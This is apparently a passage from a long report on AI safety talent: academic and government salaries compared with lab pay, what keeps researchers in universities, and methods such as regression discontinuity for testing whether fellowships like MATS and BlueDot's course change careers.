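| Team lead, Alan Turing Institute | £70,179–£85,000 | $91,000–$111,000 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | $111,000–$124,000 |
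| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | $163,000–$176,000 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 | $189,000 |
| Researcher at a leading laboratory | Assumed, for comparison | $350,000 |

The last row is an assumption and excludes shares, which can add a lot to a company's offer but are hard to value. On these figures, moving to a leading laboratory would quadruple a postdoc's pay and double an assistant professor's. A scientist at AISI's level 7 would give up somewhat less than half the company salary by staying.

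Some fellowships now pay more than academic posts that require a doctorate. The stipend for the MATS extension comes to about $92,000 over a full year, slightly more than the median postdoc earns. A fellow who wants to become a professor may therefore have to take a pay cut to start a postdoc.

### Other reasons to leave

Better pay would not keep everyone. Among 773 American faculty members from any subject who had left their institutions, a larger salary and lack of tenure were among the factors that distinguished those who left academia from those who moved to another university. But the two groups gave much the same reasons for leaving. A university that addresses the reasons its staff move to other universities may therefore also lose fewer of them to companies.

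#### Computing and access to models

In 2021, companies' image-recognition models were on average 29 times larger than those built at universities. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who studied industry's growing role in AI research, told MIT Sloan that academics were being priced out of the field. Public computing schemes help with the cost, but they don't give researchers access to companies' unreleased models.

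If access to computing is a major reason researchers leave, those who receive large public computing allocations should stay longer than similar researchers who don't. The agencies that award the allocations already have the names of both groups, so they could check. The comparison would be less useful for theorists, who may leave for other reasons.

#### Too few permanent posts

Many research jobs in universities and public institutes are temporary. The Alan Turing Institute advertised its research associate posts on fixed-term contracts, and even its team lead post lasts only two years. Some of the growth in academic jobs for new AI PhDs may also be in temporary posts. In 2025, computing departments reported hiring 113 people straight from a PhD, and 57 of them became postdocs.

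In the same year, departments in the Taulbee Survey awarded about 2,200 computing doctorates and tried to fill 388 assistant professor posts, but filled only 303. Of the departments that explained why posts at any level had stayed empty, 46% gave rejected offers as the main reason and 21% gave the lack of a suitable candidate. Extra permanent posts would help the many graduates who never get an offer, but departments would also have to make the posts more attractive to their first choices. Some of the candidates who declined probably went to another university and so stayed in academia.

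#### Immigration rules

In 2024, 55% of the people who earned doctorates in AI software fields in the United States were not American residents. Stanford HAI expects fewer such graduates in the coming years because the federal government has revoked student visas and discouraged international enrolment. The number of new computer science doctoral students fell by 15% in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*. Yet applications from abroad for computing doctorates had risen by 88% in three years, so a lack of interest did not cause the fall. Departments may have offered fewer places, or some students may have been unable to come.

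Security rules also make it harder for government institutes to hire from abroad. AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, but some of its jobs require a security clearance, for which a candidate usually needs at least two years of recent residence in Britain. Candidates for the level 6 and 7 post in the table must also be willing to undergo a stricter check, which usually requires ten years of residence. A foreign researcher could qualify for the visa and the salary but still be unable to start for years. Institutes can reduce this problem by limiting secret work to a few posts and opening the rest to newcomers.

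### What might persuade researchers to stay

#### Salary supplements

AISI pays technical staff an allowance on top of the civil service salary. At level 4, the allowance at least doubles the basic salary of £42,495, which is less than a research associate earns at the Alan Turing Institute. At level 7, the allowance is £76,230, more than half of the package. The government contributes 28.97% of the basic salary to a pension, but nothing on the allowance. At level 7 it contributes about £19,900 a year, but would contribute £42,000 if the same rate applied to the whole package.

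The allowance lets AISI pay more than ordinary civil service grades permit. It is unclear how many of its researchers would have joined for the basic salary alone. Resolution still recruited members of AISI's alignment team, although they may have left more for the larger budget and greater freedom than for pay.

A pay supplement at one public institute can also attract people from another. A research associate at the Alan Turing Institute could nearly double their pay by moving to AISI at level 4. AISI would gain a researcher, but the number of people working outside the companies would stay the same. A government that wants to increase that number should look at where an institute's recruits came from as well as how many it hired.

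#### Long fellowships

A long fellowship can give researchers some of the freedom and resources that a company would offer, because it funds their own programme of work. In November 2026, UKRI announced more than £39 million for 20 Turing AI Fellows, an average of nearly £2 million each. If an average award lasted five years, it would provide £390,000 a year, enough for the fellow and several junior researchers.

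Three of the new fellowships are meant to attract leading AI researchers to Britain and 17 support experts from other disciplines who want to use AI, so they are not intended to keep AI safety researchers in universities. Neil Cummins of the London School of Economics, for example, will use AI to study more than a million handwritten wills. Jocelyn Monroe's work at Oxford is closer to safety research, because she will use the search for dark matter to develop more trustworthy systems for detecting very rare events.

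Canada's Research Chairs, which provide salaries and research funds, have a good reputation for attracting leading scholars and keeping them in the country, but a scholar can stay in Canada and still leave a university for a company. To find out whether long fellowships keep people in universities, funders would have to report where former fellows and rejected finalists work several years after the award.

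#### Joint appointments and leave

A joint appointment lets a professor work part time for a company without resigning from the university. The professor may gain access to company models and a second salary, and students keep their supervisor. However, a professor who moves to half time may be able to supervise only three students instead of six. The professor may also be unable to publish research that uses the company's information, or to assess the company impartially. Universities can forbid the arrangement, as Oxford did when Allan Dafoe joined DeepMind.

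Leave with a right of return lets a professor try a company job for a year or two without giving up a permanent post. This may persuade some people to come back, but it may also tempt others to go who would never have resigned. In a hypothetical case, four professors resign for good if the university offers no leave. If it does offer leave, ten go for two years and seven return. The university permanently loses three professors instead of four, but it also loses 14 years of work while the other seven are away. The one additional professor it keeps would have to stay for 14 years to make up for that. If only six returned, the university would be worse off than without the scheme.

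That calculation leaves out what people learn at a company, which could be the strongest argument for leave. A professor who has seen how a leading laboratory tests its models can teach students to ask better questions about the results, within the limits of any confidentiality agreement. Someone else will need to supervise the professor's students in the meantime, and the university should appoint that person before approving the leave.

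Returning to academia without such a guarantee is possible but uncommon. Only 13% of the people computing departments hired in 2025 came from industry. Of the 218 new assistant professors, at most about 25 could have come from there. It is hard to find evidence on whether leave schemes or joint appointments increase the number of AI researchers who stay. Universities could start to collect it by recording how many people take leave, how many return, and how many are still there five years later.

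#### Better-paid independent institutes

An institute can pay more than a university without having to raise salaries in every other department. Resolution's high salaries may keep researchers from joining the AI companies, but they can also draw researchers away from universities. A mathematician who gives up a tenured post to join such an institute can still do safety research, but supervising doctoral students is no longer a routine part of the job.

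The institute could offset this by paying for part of a scientist's time at a university, so the scientist keeps teaching. The university would need to allow the higher salary, and the contract would need to protect the teaching time from the institute's deadlines.

Funders can also discourage people from leaving. The Future of Life Institute, for example, required fellows who joined certain companies to give half their pay to charity. On the assumed company salary of $350,000, that would leave $175,000 before tax, about what an assistant professor earns over twelve months. The condition would remove most of the financial reason to leave, but the company's models and computers would still attract researchers.

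### Whether a job at a leading laboratory is a loss

People who build research capacity disagree about whether it is good when a graduate joins a leading laboratory. Supporters argue that these companies train the models that could cause serious harm, so someone on a safety team can find a fault before release and persuade colleagues to fix it, while an outsider may learn of it months later. They also argue that if everyone who worries about AI risk refuses to work at the companies, people who worry less will test the models.

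Critics answer that the companies create the risk, and that good safety staff help them build and sell more capable models. The Future of Life Institute considers even safety jobs at these companies harmful on balance. A graduate who joins a company also stops being an independent critic. Employees know more than outsiders, but confidentiality agreements and loyalty to colleagues may stop them from sharing what they know. Some speak out, as Zoë Hitzig and Mrinank Sharma did in February 2026, but both were leaving their companies.

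*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* gives the critics limited support. It found that researchers' work tended to become less novel and less influential after they joined industry. But companies may keep their best results secret, and they may hire people after an unusually successful period that few could repeat anywhere. The study also covers AI researchers in general, and a safety researcher can prevent a harmful release without publishing anything.

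Much of the disagreement is about who would have done the job otherwise. If the company's second choice would have done 90% as well, hiring the graduate adds only 10% of the value of the post. If the university's second choice would do only half as well, the university loses 50% of the value of its post. The move is then worthwhile only if the company post matters more than five times as much for safety as the university post. Whether someone believes it does may depend on how much influence they think outsiders have on the companies and safety teams have on releases.

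The most useful evidence for settling the question would be what researchers do after joining a leading laboratory. A study could follow everyone who moved to one from a university or fellowship in a given year, and record their roles after one, three and five years. The critics' case would be stronger if many had left safety teams to make models more capable. If many had instead moved to government or university jobs, the companies would partly be training people for work elsewhere. Chris Clay's estimate that about 4.5% of fellowship alumni work at the laboratories outside explicit safety teams is a useful start, but it covers a single point in time and so cannot show who changed teams.

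Researchers could also ask whether safety staff change what companies do. Former employees could describe times when a safety team asked for a delay or restriction, and company records could show how often managers agreed. Press releases about delayed models are weaker evidence, because companies choose which delays to announce and may have had commercial reasons for them. It would also help to compare how often a company's safety staff and outsiders publish results that embarrass it.

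When a graduate turns down a job outside the leading laboratories, the size of the loss there depends mainly on what happens to that job. The loss is small if a university fills it within a few months with someone almost as good, but much larger than one person if it stays empty or a research group closes. Departments know what happened to their own posts and could report it.

I think a programme that promises to strengthen universities and public institutes should count a researcher's move to a leading laboratory as a loss, even if it believes the move made AI safer. A programme that aims more broadly to reduce AI risk can reasonably count the move as a success, provided it checks whether the researcher is still doing safety work a few years later.

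## Testing whether a programme changed anyone's career

When a fellow takes a safety job after a programme, the organisers can't claim to have added a researcher to the field until they have considered what would have happened without the programme. The fellow might have entered the field anyway, or the employer might have hired someone equally good.

Suppose 100 people finish a fellowship and 60 of them take safety jobs. If 45 of the 60 would have found safety jobs anyway, the fellowship changed 15 careers. If ten of those 15 jobs would otherwise have gone to equally good people, who left the field because they weren't hired, the fellowship added a net five researchers.

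### What the programmes publish

Laura Thomas-Walters, who found few response rates in her 2026 audit of 17 programmes, mainly looked for evidence on the first question. She is a professional evaluator, new to AI safety, with no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to search their public material, then checked every figure against the live page.

| What she looked for | Programmes that published it, out of 17 |
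|---|---|
| A comparison group, such as rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| A full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind their claims | 2 |
| Warnings about the method beside the main figure | 2 |

Every programme that discussed what would have happened without it relied on asking participants. In a MATS survey answered by 46% of alumni, 78% of respondents said a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The survey result combines the two answers, so we can't tell how many respondents chose only "possibly". In its analysis of a later survey, MATS warns that such answers are alumni's subjective views and treats them as evidence of an upper bound on its effect.

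The older survey also found that 30% of alumni would have taken part without a stipend, the result that most struck Thomas-Walters. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so MATS may be reporting its success at selecting people as the effect of its training. The survey result is weaker evidence than she suggests, since an unpaid place would still have come with a mentor, and people might accept such a place because they could not find a mentor any other way. These alumni's answers show that the stipend mattered less to them than the rest of the programme, but not how their careers would have gone without a place.

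She also noticed that the programmes with the most money tended to share the fewest details. AI Safety Camp, which has run on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only one that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. BlueDot Impact, which has raised $35 million, did not define its "impactful roles". Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the camp probably commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was going badly, and that well-funded programmes had less reason to commission one. If so, large funders have been paying for these programmes without requiring them to publish evidence.

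ML4Good was not among the 17. After the audit, it published an assessment that it had first used in a funding application, which includes the full cost of each outcome. ML4Good chose its measures after the boot camps but before it surveyed alumni. The assessment has no comparison group, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort.

### BlueDot's 2022 course

One course provider, BlueDot Impact, has gone beyond a placement rate and estimated its own effect. Its *2022 AI alignment course impact* follows the 342 people it offered places on its second alignment course, out of 450 applications. BlueDot judged from application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 were already working on AI safety. In January 2024 it surveyed the 342 and searched for each of them online, and it counted 123 who were working roughly full time on AI safety.

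That leaves 105 newcomers. On their application forms, 85 had said they wanted a career in AI safety and had tentative plans for getting one. The other 20 had planned a different career or none at all. BlueDot compared their original plans with what they had done since and their survey answers, and concluded that they were in the field because of the course.

| Group | People | Share of the 342 |
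|---|---|---|
| In full-time safety work in January 2024 | 123 | 36% |
| Of these, not in the field when the course began | 105 | 31% |
| Of these, had shown no interest in such a career | 20 | 6% |

BlueDot gives the first share as 37%, which is slightly too high. For the last group, it credits the course with "most of the 20" in one place and all 20 in another. If "most" means 15, the share falls to 4%.

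The true effect could be larger or smaller than 6%. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew much attention to AI, so some of the 20 might have become interested without the course. But some of the 85 might have given up on the career they wanted without it. If the course kept ten of them from giving up, it changed 30 careers in total, or 9% of the cohort. BlueDot believes it helped the 85 find good roles sooner, but does not estimate how many months they saved.

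The course cost about £440 per student, or £150,000 in total. That is £1,200 for each person who later worked in AI safety, but £7,500 for each of the 20 people whose careers BlueDot thinks the course changed. BlueDot does not say whether the £440 includes staff time. Two people spent two weeks reading applications, and one employee then spent three months running the course.

Jamie Bernardi, who ran the course with a colleague, wrote in 2024 that a provider can never know which steps participants took because of the course, since they are already interested when they enrol. This is true of any one participant, but BlueDot could have estimated the average effect better by looking up the 108 applicants it did not offer a place, since their application forms asked for the same information.

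### The outside assessment of AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into small teams that work on a project with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, published in January 2024. Arb surveyed participants from every camp, and 24 replied, about 10% of the total. To rely less on the people who replied, Arb also traced the careers of 101 participants in three online camps.

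| Evidence that the camp produced a researcher | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI came after the camp | 21 of 101 | 21% |
| The same, excluding people with earlier research experience in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 | 8% |
| Survey respondents who called the camp pivotal | 4 of 24 | 17% |
| The same four, if the camp was pivotal for nobody else | 4 of 249 | 1.6% |

Arb trusted the 8% estimate most, and was 70% confident that future camps would turn between 5% and 10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. The estimate for BlueDot's course falls in the same range, although the two assessors used different methods. Arb sensibly excluded publications that came directly out of camp projects. But counting publications misses anyone who became an engineer or a policy adviser, and Arb still had to judge which of the 21 people had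 really changed direction.

Arb was not fully independent of the camp, because both its directors had attended one and the organisers commented on a draft. Sam Holton, who carried out the investigation, had expected to find almost nobody whose career the camp had changed, but found several clear cases. He acknowledged that the camp draws people already interested in AI safety who may not have needed it.

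For a programme with about 100 participants a year, Arb estimated the cost of each new researcher at between $6,000 and $60,000. Most of that range comes from the proposed budget, which ran from $60,000 to $300,000. For comparison, a grant for someone retraining in AI safety cost an average of $53,000 a year.

The value of a new researcher is even harder to estimate. In the discussion below the assessment, Holton first assumed a cost of $30,000 per researcher and ten years of work, which gives 333 years of research per $1 million. A reader objected that work done sooner should count for more. If each year is worth 20% less than the one before, ten years count as about four and a half. Counting only the half of new researchers who become scientists, not engineers, reduces the total to about 75 years. If those people take three years to start, the total halves again, even though the camp's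 cost and results are the same throughout.

A selective fellowship has to change a larger share of its participants' careers to justify its cost. On its winter 2027 terms, MATS pays $43,200 per fellow in stipend and computing, before housing, staff or any extension. Those two items alone would cost $432,000 per career changed if MATS changed one fellow's career in ten, and $86,400 if it changed half. MATS takes people who are further along than the camp's participants, so each career it changes may be worth more, but a funder can't compare the two programmes without an estimate of MATS's effect.

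### What MATS replied

Kidd's main reply to the audit was that MATS exists to get talented people into AI safety careers quickly, so not every fellow has to owe their career to it. Thomas-Walters answered that speed is easier to test, because anyone can see when a person started their first safety job. A researcher could count the months of safety work each applicant did in the two years after the admissions decision. If fellows averaged 16 months and similar rejected applicants averaged ten, the fellowship would have added six months of safety work per fellow.

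Readers then suggested that, for one round, MATS choose fellows by lottery from its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who pick their own fellows, and that the best mentors would leave if they had to take others. He also thinks very powerful AI is only a few years away, so a weaker cohort could do lasting harm. Thomas-Walters pointed out that her own proposal, a study of past applicants, needs no lottery and would not change who gets a place or which fellow a mentor works with. Kidd also worried that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear, but cohorts that finished two years ago have already passed that point.

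According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated the effects of MATS in detail several times but has never published the results. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, written by a member of the Coefficient Giving team that funds such programmes, cites the team's own surveys as evidence of large effects. These investigations may be thorough, but a funder assessing its own grants has a reason to judge them favourably, and other programmes can't learn from unpublished results.

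Kidd at first doubted that an independent analysis would be better, because judging the value of safety research takes close knowledge of the field. He later agreed that a capable outside team would be better, and said he would fund one himself if that would not be a conflict of interest. An evaluator can find out without expert help whether a paper's author has a job, but needs that help to judge whether the paper reduced the danger from AI.

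Programmes are worth testing because even a fellowship that every fellow enjoys can do harm if it occupies mentors whom employers need. One reader thought testing was a waste of effort, on the grounds that the programmes obviously work and at worst do no harm.

### Comparing people on either side of a cutoff

Rejected applicants as a group are a poor comparison for fellows, since programmes try to choose the strongest people. Applicants who scored just below the admission cutoff are much more similar to fellows, and regression discontinuity estimates a programme's effect by comparing them with people who scored just above it.

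The method relies on small differences in score being mostly luck. LawrenceC's essay on noisy evaluations gives some evidence for this. It describes a senior researcher who compared how promising 60 junior researchers had seemed at first with how they later turned out. Ratings did not change on average, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

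A researcher first collects the cutoff and each applicant's score at the time of the decision. The scores must not have been adjusted to let favourites in. An unusual number of applicants just above the cutoff would suggest adjustment, as would a sudden jump there in something the programme could not have caused, such as earlier publications. It also helps to check how much two reviewers' scores for the same application differ. One reader of the audit, who had managed technical hiring in industry, described a panel whose members turned out to disagree about what made a strong candidate.

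The method would need to change for MATS, because its mentors often choose people with middling scores and there is no single score above which everyone gets in. A researcher could instead take each mentor's ranked list and compare the last people who received offers with the first who did not.

The researcher has to define the outcome before anyone looks at what happened to the applicants. Thomas-Walters suggests full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. The researcher also has to decide whether a doctorate or another fellowship counts. The researcher should post the definition and the planned analysis on a public, dated register, and the programme should agree to publish the result whatever it is. Otherwise the programme could run the analysis privately and release it only if the result was flattering.

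Applicants supplied their information to get a place, not to take part in a study. Thomas-Walters says a programme needs either fresh consent or a documented assessment that it has a legitimate interest in using the data. The programme should replace names with codes before the analysis and report nothing about individuals.

The person who classifies the outcomes should not know who got in. This is difficult because fellows usually list the fellowship on LinkedIn. One assistant can copy each employment history without the programme's name, and a second can then decide whether the job meets the definition. The search should be equally thorough for fellows and rejected applicants, or the fellows will look more successful only because they were easier to find.

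The invented results below show why the researcher then has to adjust for applicants' scores. The programme admitted everyone who scored 70 or more, and each row represents the same number of people.

| Score | Admitted | In full-time safety work after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59 | No | 24% |
| 60–69 | No | 32% |
| 70–79 | Yes | 52% |
| 80–89 | Yes | 60% |

Of the admitted applicants, 56% work in AI safety, compared with 28% of the rejected ones, a gap of 28 percentage points. But on each side of the cutoff, the share rises by eight percentage points for every ten points of score, so higher scorers are more likely to work in the field with or without the programme. Extending both trends to the cutoff score of 70 gives 36% for people just below it and 48% for people just above it. The programme's estimated effect is therefore 12 percentage points, and differences between the applicants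 account for the other 16.

Some people decline their offers, and others get in from a waiting list. If 80% of those just above the cutoff took part, and 10% of those just below, being above the cutoff changed whether someone took part for only 70% of people near it. A 12-point gap in outcomes between the two groups then implies an effect of about 17 points (12 divided by 0.7) on the people whose place depended on the cutoff.

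### How many people a study needs

Even a large effect is hard to detect in one cohort. Suppose that 60% of fellows and 40% of near-miss applicants end up in safety work. A study that simply compares the two groups needs 97 people in each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With 30 in each, the same 20-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval from about 5 points in favour of the near-miss applicants to 45 points in favour of the fellows.

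A discontinuity design needs more people than a randomised trial because it has to estimate the share at the edge of each group's scores, where a fitted trend is least certain. If the scores are evenly spread and the trend on each side is a straight line, it needs about four times as many.

| Share in safety work, admitted and rejected | Plain comparison, people per group | Discontinuity design, people per side |
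|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 97 | 388 |
| 50% and 40% | 388 | 1,552 |
| 36% and 30% | 963 | 3,852 |

The last row matches the effect size BlueDot Impact claims for its 2022 course. The 108 applicants it turned away would have been enough to detect an effect of about 15 points, but too few to detect one of 6 points. BlueDot has since taught thousands of people, so it could combine several rounds.

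Most fellowships can't reach these numbers alone. LASR Labs takes 12 to 16 people per cohort, so it would need about 28 cohorts to reach 388 fellows. MATS's 120 offers and 63 waiting-list places in summer 2026 are as informative as two equal groups of 83, which is slightly too few even for a plain comparison. ML4Good is better placed, because a typical camp interviews about 40 people and admits about 20. With around 12 camps a year, each group would gain about 240 people annually. If all of them scored close enough to the cutoff to be included, ML4Good would reach 388 fellows in under two years.

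Pooling the records of several programmes is the practical solution for the rest. Each can keep its own scoring system, as long as the researcher measures how far each applicant's score was from that programme's cutoff and compares applicants within the same round. But the programmes would have to agree on one definition of success. *Improving impact infrastructure in the talent space* proposes standard measures for organisations that support careers, and an independent agency to evaluate those organisations. Coefficient Giving is considering a project to set clearer standards, and Kairos's planned database of applicants could supply some of the records.

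Pooled records would also show where near-miss applicants went. Someone LASR rejects may spend the same months at MATS. A study of LASR alone would then be comparing one fellowship with another, and could find no effect even if both work well. But pooling produces an average across programmes, which can hide a programme that has no effect.

A study that is too small may find no clear effect even if one exists, and critics could mistake that result for proof that the programme failed. The researcher should therefore state in advance the smallest effect that would justify the programme's cost, and publish the confidence interval with the results.

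### The strongest entrants

A discontinuity study estimates a programme's effect on people near the admission cutoff. A funder needs this estimate to decide whether the programme should admit 70 people instead of 60, but it does not show whether the programme should exist. A reader who had rated hundreds of applicants for ML4Good objected that a camp of 15 people is for the best three, who often achieve more than the other 12 combined. Nobody who scores as well as those three is rejected, so the study has no one to compare them with.

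Thomas-Walters replied that such people are also the most likely to enter the field without help, so a programme may change more careers among those who barely got in. This is a good answer if the outcome is having a safety job, but a weaker one if the programme's largest effect is on what strong people go on to do. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, has said that Apollo Research, which he co-founded, would not exist without MATS. He might well have found a safety job anyway, but perhaps would not have started an organisation that employs other people.

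Researchers could learn something about the strongest applicants from those who had to turn down a place for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as a refused visa or a family illness. Few applicants would be in this position in any year, which is another reason to pool records.

### Whether someone else would have filled the job

None of the 17 programmes has published evidence on the second question, and a discontinuity study can't answer it. If a fellow and a near-miss applicant compete for the same post and the fellow wins, the study records a success for the programme, though the number of filled posts has not changed.

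To find out whether a programme changed someone's career, researchers have to ask employers. Thomas-Walters suggests asking the hiring manager, when a candidate accepts, who else was in the final group and what the organisation would have done without that candidate. This takes a few minutes, and the answer is more reliable than one given a year later. Of the organisations she looked at, only 80,000 Hours had addressed a similar question. It noted that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired. 80,000 Hours had therefore found these employers new candidates, but their next choices might have been as good.

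Displacement is probably most common in junior research posts, because existing programmes already supply plenty of young researchers, according to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*. It should be less common in posts that stay empty for months, such as those for senior supervisors. The candidate who misses out may also take another safety job that would have gone unfilled, so a complete evaluation would track that person too.

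Researchers who live on grants can displace one another's projects. In the discussion of Arb Research's assessment, a reader explained that a new project displaces the weakest one the fund would otherwise have supported. Suppose a fund can support six projects, and a new researcher proposes one worth 10 on some scale. The fund drops its sixth-best project, worth perhaps 4, rather than its second-best, so the gain is 6. The gain is larger if the researcher brings in money from a government or university that would not otherwise have paid for safety work.

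A fellowship can be useful even if it adds nobody to the field. Another reader argued that programmes save employers time by testing candidates for them. Thomas-Walters agreed, and suggested asking hiring managers what it would have cost them to find the same person without the programme. An organiser who claims this benefit should report it separately from any career changes.

### Evidence from other research training

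Researchers in other fields have compared successful and unsuccessful applicants on a large scale. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied recent PhDs who had applied to a €2 billion Dutch grant scheme. Over the next eight years, those who had scored just above the cutoff received more than twice as much research funding as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000. The researchers found no evidence that the winners did better later because the first grant had paid for better work. Part of the gap arose because unsuccessful applicants applied less often for other grants.

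That last finding matters for studies of AI safety programmes because, if rejection discourages people, it explains some of the gap between fellows and near-miss applicants. Suppose the gap is 20 points, with 12 due to the fellowship's help and 8 to discouragement. Without the fellowship, nobody would be helped or rejected, so the 20-point gap overstates what the programme adds. The Dutch scheme also distributed a limited budget, so some of the winners' extra money was money that other scientists did not get.

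*The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) used successful and unsuccessful applications from 1980 to 2000 to study fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. In a discontinuity analysis, a fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of roughly 20%. All the applicants were already well into research careers, and those who were turned down could often find another postdoctoral post. The result is therefore useful for judging what a fellowship might do for someone who already has a doctorate, but of little use for judging what it might do for a beginner.

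The closest parallel to a short programme meant to change careers comes from Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness (2021). *Long-term effects from early exposure to research* follows 3,075 medical graduates who applied to train in research at the NIH between 1965 and 1975. The researchers compared those who attended with applicants who had passed the first round of selection but not been chosen, and adjusted for recorded differences between them. Trainees were about twice as likely to take a research-focused position afterwards. They also published more, won more grants and were less likely to give up research for purely clinical work.

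The NIH study did not use a cutoff, so the interviewers may have picked people whose commitment to research did not show in the records. The training also lasted two years or more, far longer than a ten-week fellowship, and offered an alternative to being drafted for the Vietnam War. Many applicants may therefore have been less interested in research than those who now apply to MATS, which would have left the NIH programme more room to change their minds.

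A study of start-ups suggests that researchers should test the parts of a programme separately. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2018) used a discontinuity design to study Start-Up Chile, a government programme for new companies. They found no evidence that money and a shared office improved a company's performance, but companies that also received business training did better. AI safety fellowships also combine several parts, including a stipend, an office, a mentor and contact with other fellows, and a funder might get most of the benefit by paying for only some of these.

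All four studies make it more plausible that selective support can change what people go on to do. A funder could not apply their figures to an AI safety fellowship, because the applicants, the length of support and the available jobs were too different, but their methods are easier to reuse. Funders who expect powerful AI within a few years may feel unable to wait as long as these researchers did, but they can study people who applied years ago. MATS rejected two thirds of its applicants in summer 2022, and a researcher could now compare four years of the rejected applicants' careers with those of the people it accepted.
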